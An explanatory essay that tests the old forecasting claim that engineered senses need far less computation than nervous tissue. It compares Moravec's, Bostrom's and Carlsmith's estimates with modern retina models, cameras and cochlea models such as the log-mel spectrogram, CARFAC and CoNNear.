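# Were engineered perception systems simpler than their biological counterparts?

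## The claim that engineered senses would be cheaper

Animals use nervous tissue to turn light, sound and touch into information they can use, such as the direction of a footstep. Engineers have spent decades building machines that do parts of this work with cameras, microphones and computers. In the 1980s and 1990s, a few people forecasting when artificial intelligence would arrive argued that natural selection builds senses wastefully, and that an engineer who worked out what a piece of nervous tissue does could get the same result with orders of magnitude less computation.

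When the prediction was made, few machines could see or hear well enough to test it. Machines now recognise objects in photographs and transcribe speech, so the comparison is possible. It still takes some care, because brains and computers are measured in different units.

### Neurons, parameters and FLOP/s

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals, and an adult human brain contains about 86 billion of them. Each one receives input through branching fibres called dendrites. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along another fibre to the synapses, its connections to other neurons. A spike that arrives at a synapse slightly raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving cell. Neuroscientists call the size of that change the strength of the synapse, and experience alters it.

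An artificial neural network keeps this outline and drops nearly all the biology. Each unit is a number, computed by multiplying the incoming numbers by a set of weights, adding up the products and passing the total through a simple function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. The weights are the network's parameters, adjustable numbers that engineers set by training, which means running the network on many examples and correcting it slightly each time. The usual biological counterpart of a parameter is the strength of a synapse, though the match is loose. Most estimates of the information in one synapse's strength lie between a fraction of a bit and about five bits, whereas engineers commonly store a parameter in 16 or 32 bits.

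The standard unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Texts from the 1990s use "instructions", "calculations" or "ops" instead, often in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). These units are only roughly comparable with FLOP/s, but that matters less here because the disputes are about factors of a thousand. Large numbers are written in shorthand, so 1e14 means a one followed by fourteen zeros.

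Running a trained network on new input is called inference, and it takes far less computation than training. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of ResNet-152, which labels photographs. It needs about 1e10 FLOP to classify one image and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. Anyone who compares a machine with an animal therefore has to say which of the two they are counting. The early forecasters mostly meant the computation needed to run a system. A count in FLOP/s also leaves out memory, which they estimated separately, and the movement of data inside a machine.

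### Programs in place of a thousand neurons

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the fullest statement of the prediction. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) compared the retina with robot-vision programs that did similar work and scaled the result up to the whole brain. He estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 1e14 instructions per second, which is 1,000 instructions per second for each of its 100 billion neurons.

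Moravec acknowledged that 1,000 instructions per second are probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in that time. But his estimate was for "very efficient programs that imitate the aggregate function of thousand-neuron assemblies", which don't need to simulate individual neurons. Such a program can use a million instructions per second for each group of a thousand neurons, in any way that produces the right output.

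The prediction rests on the distinction between emulation and functional replacement. An emulation reproduces the activity of the tissue's own cells, while a functional replacement does the same job by any method. Emulation can require enormous resources, which is consistent with the early claim. Working at a coarser level of detail lets engineers look for shortcuts that a cell-by-cell copy could not use. But finding them gets harder as the level gets coarser, because the biology provides less guidance on what to build.

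In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument but started from a count of the brain's parts: 1e11 neurons, 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second per synapse and 5 bits per signal. He rounded the total to 1e17 operations per second. He treated this as close to an upper bound because it assumed "no redundancy" in the brain, and he thought the brain had a great deal. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to be distinguishable from noise. He expected that once researchers understood neurons well enough to wire artificial ones into a working brain, they would also be able to replace whole modules of 1,000 neurons with something that needed less computation than simulating each neuron separately. That might bring the estimate down to Moravec's 1e14.

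Readers of Bostrom's argument tend to forget his condition that engineers must be able to build such modules without first building a whole brain. Otherwise the saving comes too late to help, since they would already have a machine with human abilities. Perception looks like the best candidate for meeting this condition, because engineers can build an edge detector, or a program that recognises spoken digits, and test whether it works without a brain.

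### Why nervous tissue might be wasteful

Both authors thought natural selection was constrained in ways that engineers are not, rather than inept. Carlsmith later listed these constraints: the brain's volume and energy consumption, its need to grow and maintain itself, the size of the genome, the slow and unreliable elements available, and the inability to redesign the system from scratch.

A neuron fires at most about 1,000 times a second, so it fits no more than a hundred pulses into a tenth of a second. A chip with a clock of 1e9 ticks per second fits a hundred million steps into the same interval. The chip can therefore use methods that need a long chain of steps, each waiting for the last, which the neuron is too slow to carry out. In a 1998 exchange over his paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, collected in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) by Robin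 Hanson and others, Moravec described the brain as "stuck with shallow masses of very slow components". But slowness alone does not mean more operations, since a thousand slow parts working side by side may perform exactly as many as one fast part working through the same list. The fast machine needs fewer parts, but it needs fewer operations only if its speed makes a better method possible.

The argument from noise is stronger. A spike that reaches a synapse does not reliably release any neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries the signal across. The chance of release can be below 10 percent at some sites and above 90 percent at others. One remedy is to average many cells that carry the same signal. If the noise in each cell is independent, averaging n cells reduces it by a factor of the square root of n, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many cells. A digital computer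 gets the same gain from between three and four extra bits. The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that synapses are noisy and silicon is not, and that the brain uses huge numbers of neurons to represent a single variable, probably because one neuron cannot do it robustly. Some direct evidence comes from a 2017 paper that Carlsmith cites, in which Wärnberg and Kumar suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons can be described by about ten variables. That would leave a lot of room for compression, although the simple tasks that laboratory animals perform may make their brain activity look simpler than it is.

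The size of the genome also limits biological brains. Moravec pointed out in a 1988 book that some 1e10 bits of human DNA cannot specify the wiring of each of 1e14 synapses; even at one bit per synapse, the genome would be 10,000 times too small. Human brains therefore consist largely of regular, repeated structures that learning then refines. An engineer with a hard disk does not have this limit. Moravec noticed that the argument does not apply to insects. A few hundred million bits of genome are enough to specify the connections of an insect's hundred thousand neurons, and much of that wiring does seem to be present from birth, so a shortage of DNA would not explain why insect senses are wasteful, if they are.

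Energy limits how often neurons can fire. Lennie estimated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, so most neurons must stay quiet most of the time. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of the cells in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so seldom that standard recordings may miss them. This is wasteful if measured by the number of cells per signal, but it may be quite efficient if measured by the number of signals the brain uses.

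An engineer can scrap an old design, but every change to an eye has to leave an animal that can still see. Moravec observed in 1988 that neurons communicate by releasing chemicals that act on the membranes of other cells, a mechanism found even in the simplest free-swimming bacteria, and wrote that animals "seem to be stuck with this arrangement".

Moravec also saw an advantage in how robots could learn. Each animal learns for itself, so it has to carry the machinery of learning all its life. A factory can train one program on a large computer, perhaps with a thousand times the power that fits inside a robot, and then copy the finished settings into every robot it sells. "Decoupling training from use will allow robots to do more with less", he predicted. Trained networks are copied this way today.

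### Why it might not be

There is a reasonable argument for the opposite view. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection has favored animals that saw or heard slightly better, or did so equally well on less food. One might therefore expect nervous systems to use every physical mechanism available, including many that engineers have not yet noticed. Carlsmith gives this as a reason why estimates of the brain's computation could be too low.

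Some biological systems are hard to call wasteful. Kempes and colleagues calculated in 2017 that a cell assembling a protein uses several orders of magnitude less energy per step than the best supercomputers, and comes within about a factor of ten of the physical minimum. Neurons in an owl's auditory system respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds, though a single spike lasts about a hundred times as long. Nervous tissue can also do some arithmetic with almost no extra machinery, because two electrical currents that flow into the same wire add together, whereas a digital chip needs a circuit to do the addition.

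In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. They needed seven layers with 128 channels each, which Carlsmith calculates would take about 2e10 FLOP/s, twenty million times Moravec's allowance of 1,000 instructions. This is perhaps the most difficult result for anyone who hopes to replace a thousand neurons with little computation, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. When the team removed one type of receptor from the neuron model, a far smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough, and they expected that someone would find a smaller network for the full model. Predicting what a thing does can also take a great deal of computation even when the thing computes nothing useful. Carlsmith compares this to a supercomputer forecasting a hurricane.

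The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that evolution works "by adding complexity, rather than by simplification", and he took this as a reason to expect that the complexity matters. An engineer could start from the same premise and conclude that evolution left unnecessary complexity in place. Settling the question requires a quantitative comparison between a piece of tissue and a machine that does the same job, not general arguments about natural selection.

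### Counting synapses and spikes

An engineer can easily read the number of parameters and operations off a machine's design. The usual method for estimating a biological system's computation multiplies the number of synapses, the average number of spikes that reach each synapse per second, and the number of FLOP needed to reproduce what one spike does at a synapse.

Carlsmith, who consulted more than thirty experts for a study published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, assumed that the human brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. He settled on a firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, largely because of the energy limits above, which gives 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second. His low estimate for each of these is one FLOP, enough to add the synapse's strength to the receiving cell's voltage. His high estimate is 100 FLOP, which covers a published estimate of 40 for how a spike's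 effect rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds and leaves a margin for other complications. The total is therefore 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

Two further items could have raised Carlsmith's total but, by his estimate, do not. The first is computing whether each neuron fires, which for 1e11 neurons at between 100 and a million FLOP/s each again comes to 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. The second is learning, which might take another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. Carlsmith acknowledges that these estimates are rough and calls their high and low ends neither principled nor fully independent. He thought 1e15 FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software.

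Bostrom assumed 100 signals per second at each synapse. Replacing that figure with Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1, and changing nothing else in Bostrom's calculation, lowers his estimate from about 2.5e17 to between 2.5e14 and 2.5e15. The gap between this estimate and Moravec's 1e14, which Bostrom had attributed to redundancy in the brain, shrinks from a factor of a thousand or more to between 2.5 and 25. Much of the apparent waste came from overestimating how often neurons fire, and any claim of a large saving could rest on a similar overestimate.

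Moravec distrusted all such counts. In the 1998 commentary, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg had estimated 1e16 events per second, based on about 1e8 columns of cortical cells, 1e14 links between them, and 100 spikes per second along each link. Moravec replied that the relation between primitive switching and useful results varies hugely with a system's structure, and that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it".

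Carlsmith gives an example of how much low-level activity can go into a computation. Someone who does not know how computer chips work tries to measure one by the method just described. The V100, a processor that Nvidia makes for artificial intelligence, has about 2e10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 1e9 times per second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2e19 FLOP/s, but the chip can actually perform only about 1e14. The estimate is too high by a factor of 200,000 because a single multiplication takes many transistors. Simulating an older chip, the 6502, showed a similarly large gap. When hobbyists simulated it transistor by transistor on a computer running at about 1 GHz, the simulated chip ran at about 1,000 ticks per second, so each of its ticks took roughly a million ticks of the computer's clock.

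We can't conclude that brain counts overshoot by a similar amount, because synapses differ from transistors and we can't tell from the method itself how far off it is. Counts can also be too low. Carlsmith counts computation only when a spike arrives. If synapses do something important between spikes, and a simulation has to update each of them every millisecond, the estimate starts at 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s before any extra complexity. Scaling up the neuron network of Beniaguev and colleagues to the whole brain would raise it to about 2e21. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the early 1970s he estimated the brain's switching operations at only about 1e12 per second, a hundredth of the figure he later reached by comparing functions.

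Estimates for a single sense apply the same multiplication to the tissue involved, with the same weaknesses and sometimes new ones. For example, the light-sensitive cells of the retina do not fire spikes.

### Three claims and one condition

"Simpler" and "cheaper" can mean several things, and the early authors slid between them. At least three separate claims are worth testing.

One version of the claim is that the machine needs fewer parameters than the tissue has synapses. A program can apply one small filter at every position in an image, which is called weight sharing. A filter with nine weights, applied at a million positions, performs nine million multiplications with nine parameters. Tissue would need nine million synapses to do the same thing, because a synapse cannot be in two places at once. Weight sharing therefore reduces the number of parameters by a factor of a million in this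 example, but it does not reduce the amount of computation.

The claim about computation, which Moravec and Bostrom cared about most, needs a separate test that measures FLOP/s while the system is running. The result can easily differ from the result for parameters, in either direction.

The remaining claim is that the machine has a simpler design, with fewer kinds of parts, fewer special arrangements and less to specify. This claim is the hardest to quantify, and the early arguments support it least. The human genome holds at most about a gigabyte for the entire body, which limits the length of the inherited plan. A fair comparison would compare the genome with the engineer's code, and the synapses with the trained parameters. Comparing a short program with an adult visual cortex counts the results of learning only for the brain.

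All three claims share the condition that the machine must match the animal. Moravec (1998) included this condition in *Power and Presence* by rating creatures according to the power of the smallest general-purpose computer "needed to mimic their behavior". If a program does a tenth of what an eye does with a thousandth of the computation, we still know little about how much computation the rest would take. A high score on the usual measures of agreement between a model and a neuron doesn't guarantee a match either. The neuroscientist Stephen Baccus warned Carlsmith that these measures ignore what the signals mean, so a model might reproduce nearly all of the response and still miss the tiger hiding in the bushes.

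If a machine does match the animal, the computation it uses is enough for the job but may be far more than the job requires. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows that that many bricks are enough but not whether half as many would be. A matching machine that uses less computation than the animal is therefore good evidence for the early claim, provided the biological count is sound. One that uses more is weaker evidence against the claim, because a more efficient program may be possible.

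## The retina

Moravec based his estimate for the whole brain on the retina, the thin sheet of nervous tissue at the back of the eye. This part of the brain is unusually convenient to study because its input is light, its output is spikes along the optic nerve, and researchers can keep it working in a dish while they project images onto it and record the output.

### From light to spikes

The human retina has about 100 million photoreceptors, cells that turn light into a change in voltage. About 95 million are rods, which work in dim light, and 5 million are cones, which work in daylight. Photoreceptors pass their signals to bipolar cells, and bipolar cells pass them to ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Horizontal cells carry signals sideways among photoreceptors and bipolar cells, and amacrine cells do the same among bipolar and ganglion cells. The retina has only about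 a million ganglion cells, or roughly one for every hundred photoreceptors.

Meister (2025), in *The Standard Model of the Retina*, describes most of what happens in between with a short formula. Each bipolar cell adds up the light in its small patch of the image over the recent past, with positive weights for some places and moments and negative weights for others. Its synapse then rectifies the total, which means that it passes on positive values and blocks negative ones. A ganglion cell takes a weighted sum of many rectified signals:

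B = Σ K × S, and G = Σ w × N(B)

Here S is the light at each point and moment, K is the bipolar cell's set of weights, N is the rectification, w is the strength of the connection from each bipolar cell, and G is the ganglion cell's response.

Without rectification, the ganglion cell would compute a sum of sums, which is still a sum, and it could do little more than blur or sharpen the image. Because of rectification, some ganglion cells in cats fire whenever the pattern in their patch changes, even if the total light stays the same. When a set of stripes shifts by one stripe's width, some bipolar cells receive more light and others less. These changes would cancel in a plain sum, but rectification passes only the increases, so the ganglion cell fires.

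Horizontal and amacrine cells supply much of the inhibition. They typically make light around the edge of a ganglion cell's patch counteract the effect of light in the middle, so the cell signals differences in brightness rather than brightness itself. Meister puts the number of ganglion cell types at about 40, while *Cell-type specific repertoire of responses to natural scenes* (Kling, Brackbill and colleagues, 2025) gives at least 20 for primates. Different types respond to different things, such as motion in one direction or an object moving against its background.

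Bostrom's argument about redundancy has little force in the retina, because there is no large pool of duplicate cells that an engineer could replace with a single precise number. Neighbouring ganglion cells of the same type cover patches of the image that barely overlap, so roughly one cell of each type covers each point.

### A billion operations per second

Moravec treated each ganglion cell as a detector of an edge or of motion. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, and he assumed that the retina processes ten images per second, about the rate at which people stop being able to tell separate frames apart. That gives:

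1e6 ganglion cells × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1e9 instructions per second

Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected the robot-vision figures to be accurate. The frame rate is more doubtful. Moravec acknowledged that people notice flicker up to about 50 flashes per second. Using 50 images per second would raise the total to 5e9.

The estimate also leaves out a good deal of what the retina does:

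- **Light adaptation.** The light around us varies by about nine orders of magnitude over a day, while a spiking neuron can signal a range of only about two. The retina therefore keeps adjusting its sensitivity.
- **Motion anticipation.** Johnston and Lagnado (2015), in *General features of the retinal connectome determine the computation of motion anticipation*, flashed a bar at the centre of the patch that a goldfish ganglion cell responds to, and its firing peaked 62 milliseconds later. When they moved the same bar across the retina, the firing peaked 46 milliseconds before the bar reached the centre.
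- **Omitted-stimulus responses.** After a series of regular flashes, some ganglion cells fire a burst when a flash fails to arrive, at about the time when they would have responded to it.
- **Suppression during eye movements.** When the eye jumps to a new target, the image sweeps across the retina for tens of milliseconds, and the retina can damp its response.
- **The many cell types.** Edge detection and motion detection cover only part of what 20 to 40 types of ganglion cell report.

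Most of these additions seem to require fairly little computation. In Meister's model, motion anticipation follows from rectified inputs and simple assumptions about where they connect to the ganglion cell. A two-layer model with three parallel pathways is enough to reproduce the main features of the omitted-stimulus response. Light adaptation may require more computation, because it happens separately in each photoreceptor. Meister told Carlsmith that a model with three variables captures it. If that takes ten operations per cone, a hundred times a second, 5 million cones need 5e9 FLOP/s, five times Moravec's entire estimate. The omission is serious, but including light adaptation would still leave the total near 1e10 FLOP/s.

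### Networks that predict ganglion cells

Much higher estimates come from artificial networks that predict how real ganglion cells fire. Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, recorded from the retinas of larval tiger salamanders while showing them photographs that jittered as an image does when the eye makes small movements. They then built a three-layer convolutional network, which uses the same weights at every position in the image, and trained it on about 54 minutes of recordings to predict the firing of 26 ganglion cells.

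A ganglion cell's response to the same input varies from trial to trial, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus* (2020), the correlation between the network's predictions and the cells' responses was 85 to 90 percent as high as the correlation between the cells' own responses on different trials. Baccus led the laboratory that built the network.

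Although the network had learned only from jittering photographs, it also reproduced motion anticipation and omitted-stimulus responses, which its training had not directly rewarded. Nor had training directly rewarded the close resemblance between some of its internal units and bipolar and amacrine cells that the team had recorded in other salamanders. The network could not distinguish an object's motion from motion of the whole scene, but a new version trained on films of swimming fish could.

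In *Multilayer Recurrent Network Models of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*, Batty and colleagues (2017) used a recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next, to predict the responses of primate ganglion cells to a natural film. The network captured about 80 percent of the variation that was not noise.

The convolutional network needs about 2e10 FLOP to predict one second of a single cell's output. The first layer uses nearly all of that, and its results can be reused for every ganglion cell, so predicting 2,500 cells takes only 2.24e10 FLOP/s, or about 1e7 FLOP/s per cell. For the recurrent network, Carlsmith was unsure how many cells could share the computation and assumed one cell per network. His figure would be lower if several cells could share a network.

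| Estimate | Operations per cell per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for 1e6 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 100 | 10 | 1e3 | 1e9 |
| Maheswaranathan and colleagues | about 9e4 | 100 | about 1e7 | 1e13 |
| Batty and colleagues | about 1e5 | about 1,200 | about 1e8 | 1e14 |

Both networks use about a thousand times as many operations per cell at each step as Moravec allowed. The rest of the gap with his estimate comes from taking more steps per second. The two networks differ from each other almost entirely in time resolution.

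In the convolutional network, the thousandfold increase comes mainly from large filters. Each unit in the first layer covers 15 × 15 pixels at 40 successive moments, which takes 9,000 weights and 18,000 operations, and there are about four such units for every ganglion cell. Some of this computation is avoidable, because the team trained each large filter as a chain of seven 3 × 3 filters and merged them afterwards. Running the unmerged chain would give the same output with about 2.5e7 operations per step in the first layer, rather than 1.87e8. This would cut the computation per ganglion cell from about 9e6 to 2.5e6 FLOP/s.

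The network's two convolutional layers have fewer than 10,000 parameters in total, and each ganglion cell adds another 5,408. If all ganglion cells of one type could share the same parameters, a network with 40 types would need about 220,000, compared with roughly a billion synapses in the human retina. The true saving could be smaller, because real retinas don't follow exactly the same rules at every point and the network models a salamander retina. Still, a saving of about three orders of magnitude is what one would expect from weight sharing.

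Neither network is a complete substitute for a human retina. The salamander experiment used small greyscale images at a constant average brightness, and the network uses only the last 400 milliseconds of input. Seventeen of the 26 cells belonged to one fast type that responds strongly to dimming. When Baccus spoke to Carlsmith, his laboratory had not really tested dim light or checked whether the network reproduced correlations between cells, which most researchers think matter. *Higher-Order Convolution Improves Neural Predictivity in the Retina* (2025), which trains a different kind of network on the same recordings, notes that the images may also lack the patterns that approaching and receding objects produce. Batty and colleagues studied primate cells rather than salamander cells, but they tested only two types.

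### Whether smaller models do as well

Recent work has not settled how large a network is needed to model the retina. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) reports that two layers are often enough for static images, but that natural films seem to need at least three. It also reports that deep networks are currently the most successful models.

Sridhar, Vystrčilová and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, tried a much smaller model on marmoset cells. It computes the average brightness in a cell's receptive field and how much the brightness varies within it, combines the two numbers, and converts the result into a firing rate. After measuring the cell's spatial and temporal filters, they had to fit only four parameters.

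On a natural film, this model's predictions correlated with the responses of parasol cells, one of the main primate types, 5 to 6 percent better than those of a model that used only average brightness. The improvement was 32 percent for a group of large cells that respond to dimming. Predictions did not improve for midget cells, which have smaller patches and are more numerous than parasol cells in humans. On random flickering patterns, the small model also predicted responses better than a more detailed one that divided each patch into subunits, though the detailed model might have done better with more data. With a patch of 100 pixels and 40 past frames, the small model would need fewer than 1e4 operations per step. At 100 steps per second, it would use less than 1e6 FLOP/s, a tenth of what the convolutional network uses per cell. Sridhar and colleagues offer the small model as a benchmark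 for more detailed models, so it doesn't show that a tenth of the computation gives the same accuracy.

Taylor, Zenke and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species*, simplified the design instead. They trained a network with a single layer of spiking units to predict what natural films would show about a tenth of a second later. Although this training used no retinal data, the network developed motion anticipation, sensitivity to objects moving against a background and omitted-stimulus responses. With a simple readout added, it predicted ganglion cell responses in macaques, marmosets, mice and salamanders more accurately than an otherwise identical network trained to encode the present frame. The network does not adapt to changes in contrast or brightness, and it works only in greyscale.

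Smaller models now reproduce many of the effects that Moravec left out, but nobody has shown that they predict responses to natural films as accurately as the deep networks do. Baccus expects that a fairly small network could do both, given enough data.

### Copying the cells or doing their job

Moravec's program and the deep networks serve different purposes. His program is a functional replacement for the retina, so it has to locate edges and detect motion for a robot. The networks emulate the retina's output cells, so they have to reproduce when each cell fires, including quirks that a robot does not need.

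Motion anticipation can be much simpler to engineer than to emulate. Photoreceptors are slow, so without correction the retina would signal a moving object at a place it had already left. A network that emulates a ganglion cell must reproduce how the cell corrects for this delay, with the right burst of firing at each speed and position. A robot that tracks a ball with a camera can multiply the ball's speed by the camera's delay and add the result to the ball's position, which takes one multiplication and one addition for each dimension. This calculation puts the robot's hand in the right place, although it doesn't predict how ganglion cells behave.

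Some uses do require emulating the retina. An implant that replaces a damaged retina has to send signals the brain can use, and existing implants do this badly. Meister told Carlsmith that the hard part is connecting a device to the individual fibres of the optic nerve, not the computation.

The difference in goals probably does not account for the whole gap of four to five orders of magnitude, because the networks may also be much larger than emulation requires. The network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate one cortical neuron, at about 2e7 FLOP per millisecond, turned out to be much larger than necessary. In 2023 Spieler and colleagues introduced the Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron, a model whose internal variables fade at different speeds. It matched the same detailed neuron simulation with fewer than 10,000 parameters, whereas the earlier network had used millions.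 If each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, the ELM neuron needs about 2e4 FLOP per millisecond, a thousandth of the earlier figure.

Retinal cells may take even less computation to model. Meister argues that one number per cell is enough to explain most of what the retina does, even though some of its cells compute different things in different branches. A model with one weight for each of the retina's billion synapses, updated 100 times per second, would need about 2e11 FLOP/s. If such a model could predict the ganglion cells well, emulation would take about 200 times as much computation as Moravec's program, and the remaining factor of 50 to 500 would come from inefficient networks. This is a guess, since nobody has built such a model at full scale, but it fits Baccus's view that roughly one simple unit per retinal cell would be enough.

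For comparison, Carlsmith cites Sarpeshkar's estimate that the retina performs at least 1e10 FLOP/s, which assumes one multiplication per synapse 12 times per second. The choice of 12 matters a great deal, because most retinal cells do not fire spikes that could be counted to set the rate. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that Moravec's program uses a tenth of the retina's computation but performs only part of its function, while the deep networks use a thousand to ten thousand times more computation than the retina. The retina therefore gives little support to the claim that engineers can save several orders of magnitude of computation, though it does not rule out the claim.

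### What cameras do instead

Most machine vision systems have no artificial retina. An ordinary digital camera measures the brightness and colour at each pixel and sends complete frames to a processor. The neural network that receives them learns its own edge detectors, usually in its first few layers.

This arrangement can be computationally efficient. Carlsmith notes that one image classifier uses about 1e10 FLOP/s to process ten 224 × 224 colour images per second. The salamander network uses twice that on a 50 × 50 greyscale image. Much of the difference comes from the salamander network's higher frame rate, but the classifier still needs only about a quarter as many operations per pixel per frame, and it also identifies the object in the picture. Because it processes each image separately, however, it does not detect motion, which was half of what Moravec's estimate covered.

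Cameras handle uneven light more crudely than eyes do. They typically set one exposure for the whole frame, which takes almost no processing, but in a room with a sunny window, either the window comes out white or the corners come out black. A retina can adjust its sensitivity separately in each area. Engineers can partly reproduce this by combining several exposures, which requires extra processing.

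A standard camera lacks other retinal functions, such as anticipating motion and responding to a missing flash. If a robot needs to ignore frames blurred while its camera turns, a separate program has to discard them. The camera also does little to select relevant information. Meister estimates that the cones can carry about 1e9 bits per second, while perception extracts about ten, and he thinks the retina begins this reduction. With a camera, the network behind it has to do that work, so a simple front end can require more computation in later stages.

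Some engineers are building part of the retina's processing into the sensor. In an event camera, each pixel sends a signal only when the brightness it detects changes, so the camera doesn't transmit the parts of a scene that stay the same. *Neural Ganglion Sensors* (2025) extends this design by combining signals from neighbouring pixels, as ganglion cells do, and learning which combinations suit a particular task.

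## The cochlea and the early auditory pathway

The cochlea, a spiral tube in the inner ear, does for hearing roughly what the retina does for sight. It takes in a physical signal and sends spikes to the brain. But much of its work happens in a vibrating membrane rather than in nerve cells, so a count of synapses and spikes leaves that work out.

### How the ear encodes sound

Sound reaches the cochlea as a pressure wave in fluid, which moves the basilar membrane. This membrane runs the length of the cochlea and is stiff at one end and flexible at the other, so each place along it responds most strongly to a particular frequency. In humans, these frequencies range from about 20,000 Hz (cycles per second) at the stiff end to about 40 Hz at the flexible end.

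Each human ear has about 12,000 outer hair cells and 3,500 inner hair cells along the membrane. The outer hair cells change length as the membrane vibrates and push back on it, which amplifies faint sounds. They add little to loud sounds, so the membrane's movement grows much more slowly than the sound that causes it. This compression lets nerve fibres with a narrow signalling range cover a very wide range of loudness. *The CARFAC v2 Cochlear Model in Matlab, NumPy, and JAX* (Lyon, Schonberger and colleagues, 2024) describes a model in which switching off the outer hair cells lowers sensitivity by up to about 50 decibels, a factor of roughly 300 in amplitude.

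The inner hair cells pass the signal to the auditory nerve, which has about 30,000 fibres. Saddler and McDermott (2024), in *Models optimized for real-world tasks*, simulated 32,000 fibres per ear. In their simulation, 60 percent are sensitive fibres that fire about 70 times per second even in silence and reach their maximum rate at the level of ordinary conversation. The other 40 percent need louder sounds to respond, and they keep responding to further increases in sound level.

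The timing of the spikes also carries information. Fibres tend to fire at the same point in the sound wave's cycle, a pattern known as phase locking. In mammals, its upper limit is 3,000 to 5,000 Hz. No single fibre fires that often, but it can skip cycles and still fire at the same point in later ones. The brainstem compares spike timing from the two ears to work out where a sound came from.

### The log-mel spectrogram

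Engineers usually replace all of this with a log-mel spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. Many speech recognisers use it as their front end. A typical program computes it as follows:

1. It samples the microphone signal 16,000 times per second, which preserves frequencies up to 8,000 Hz.
2. Every 10 milliseconds, it takes a stretch of about 25 milliseconds (400 samples), fades the edges to avoid false frequencies, and adds zeros to reach 512 samples.
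3. It applies a Fourier transform, which separates the stretch into frequencies about 31 Hz apart. It keeps the energy at each frequency and discards the phase, the point in the cycle at which each wave starts.
4. It adds up these energies in overlapping bands, often 80 of them. The bands follow the mel scale, which is based on listeners' judgements of pitch, so they are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, much like the spacing along the basilar membrane.
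5. It takes the logarithm of each total, which compresses loud sounds.

The Fourier transform takes up most of the computation. A standard version needs about 5 × N × log2(N) operations for N samples:

5 × 512 × 9 ≈ 23,000 FLOP, and 23,000 × 100 transforms per second ≈ 2.3 million FLOP/s

The other steps add around 3,000 operations per stretch, which brings the total to about 2.6 million FLOP/s. Moravec's estimate for the retina was 400 times as high.

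This is a tiny amount of computation, but the nerve cells in the cochlea may not do much more. Saddler and McDermott's figures for spontaneous firing imply about 1.4 million spikes per second from one ear in silence. If each spike counts as one event at the synapse where it began, Carlsmith's range of 1 to 100 FLOP per event gives 1.4e6 to 1.4e8 FLOP/s, and loud sounds would raise this severalfold. The spectrogram falls near the bottom of that range. Most of its operations split the sound by frequency, which the ear does mechanically, so the spike count leaves it out.

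The reduction in complexity is clearer. A log-mel spectrogram has no trained parameters, and an engineer can specify it with a few numbers, such as the length of each stretch of audio and the number of frequency bands.

### Models that imitate the cochlea

Some researchers need a model that behaves more like the ear, for example to design hearing aids. Richard Lyon's CARFAC represents the membrane as a chain of simple filters, each passing its output to the next, as a wave travels along the membrane. A feedback loop reduces the amplification when the sound gets louder, over several time scales at once. Another stage imitates the inner hair cells, including the way they run short of neurotransmitter and recover within milliseconds.

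With 64 filters, the number used in *Bio-inspired efficient cyclostationary analysis in machine and underwater acoustic recordings* (2026), and CARFAC's default rate of 22,050 samples per second, the model performs about 1.4 million filter updates per second. If each update takes 50 operations, including the gain control and the hair cell, the total is about 7e7 FLOP/s. This rough estimate suggests that a fairly detailed cochlea model takes only about 30 times as much computation as the spectrogram.

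Researchers disagree about how faithfully CARFAC models the cochlea. *Autoencoding sensory substitution* (2019) says it reproduces human cochlear mechanics exceptionally well compared with other models. In *A convolutional neural-network model of human cochlear mechanics and filter tuning* (2020), Baby, Van Den Broucke and Verhulst object that models of this kind introduce artificial distortion when they combine a chain of filters with automatic gain control. They prefer transmission-line models, which describe each section of the membrane with differential equations. Such a model took 25 seconds on a laptop to process 52 milliseconds of sound.

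Baby and colleagues therefore trained CoNNear, a convolutional network with 11.7 million parameters, to copy the output of a transmission-line model at 201 places along the membrane. On the same laptop, it ran about a hundred times faster than the original but still too slowly to keep up with live sound. On a graphics processor it took 7 milliseconds, which is fast enough.

For pure tones up to 4,000 Hz and below 80 decibels, CoNNear's error stayed under 5 percent of the original model's peak response. When two tones are played together, a healthy ear generates extra tones that a microphone in the ear canal can pick up. CoNNear generated them too, without being trained to. It was less accurate for louder sounds and higher frequencies, probably because it was trained only on speech at 70 decibels. All these tests measure how well CoNNear copies the original model, so any mistakes in that model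 about the human ear carry over to CoNNear.

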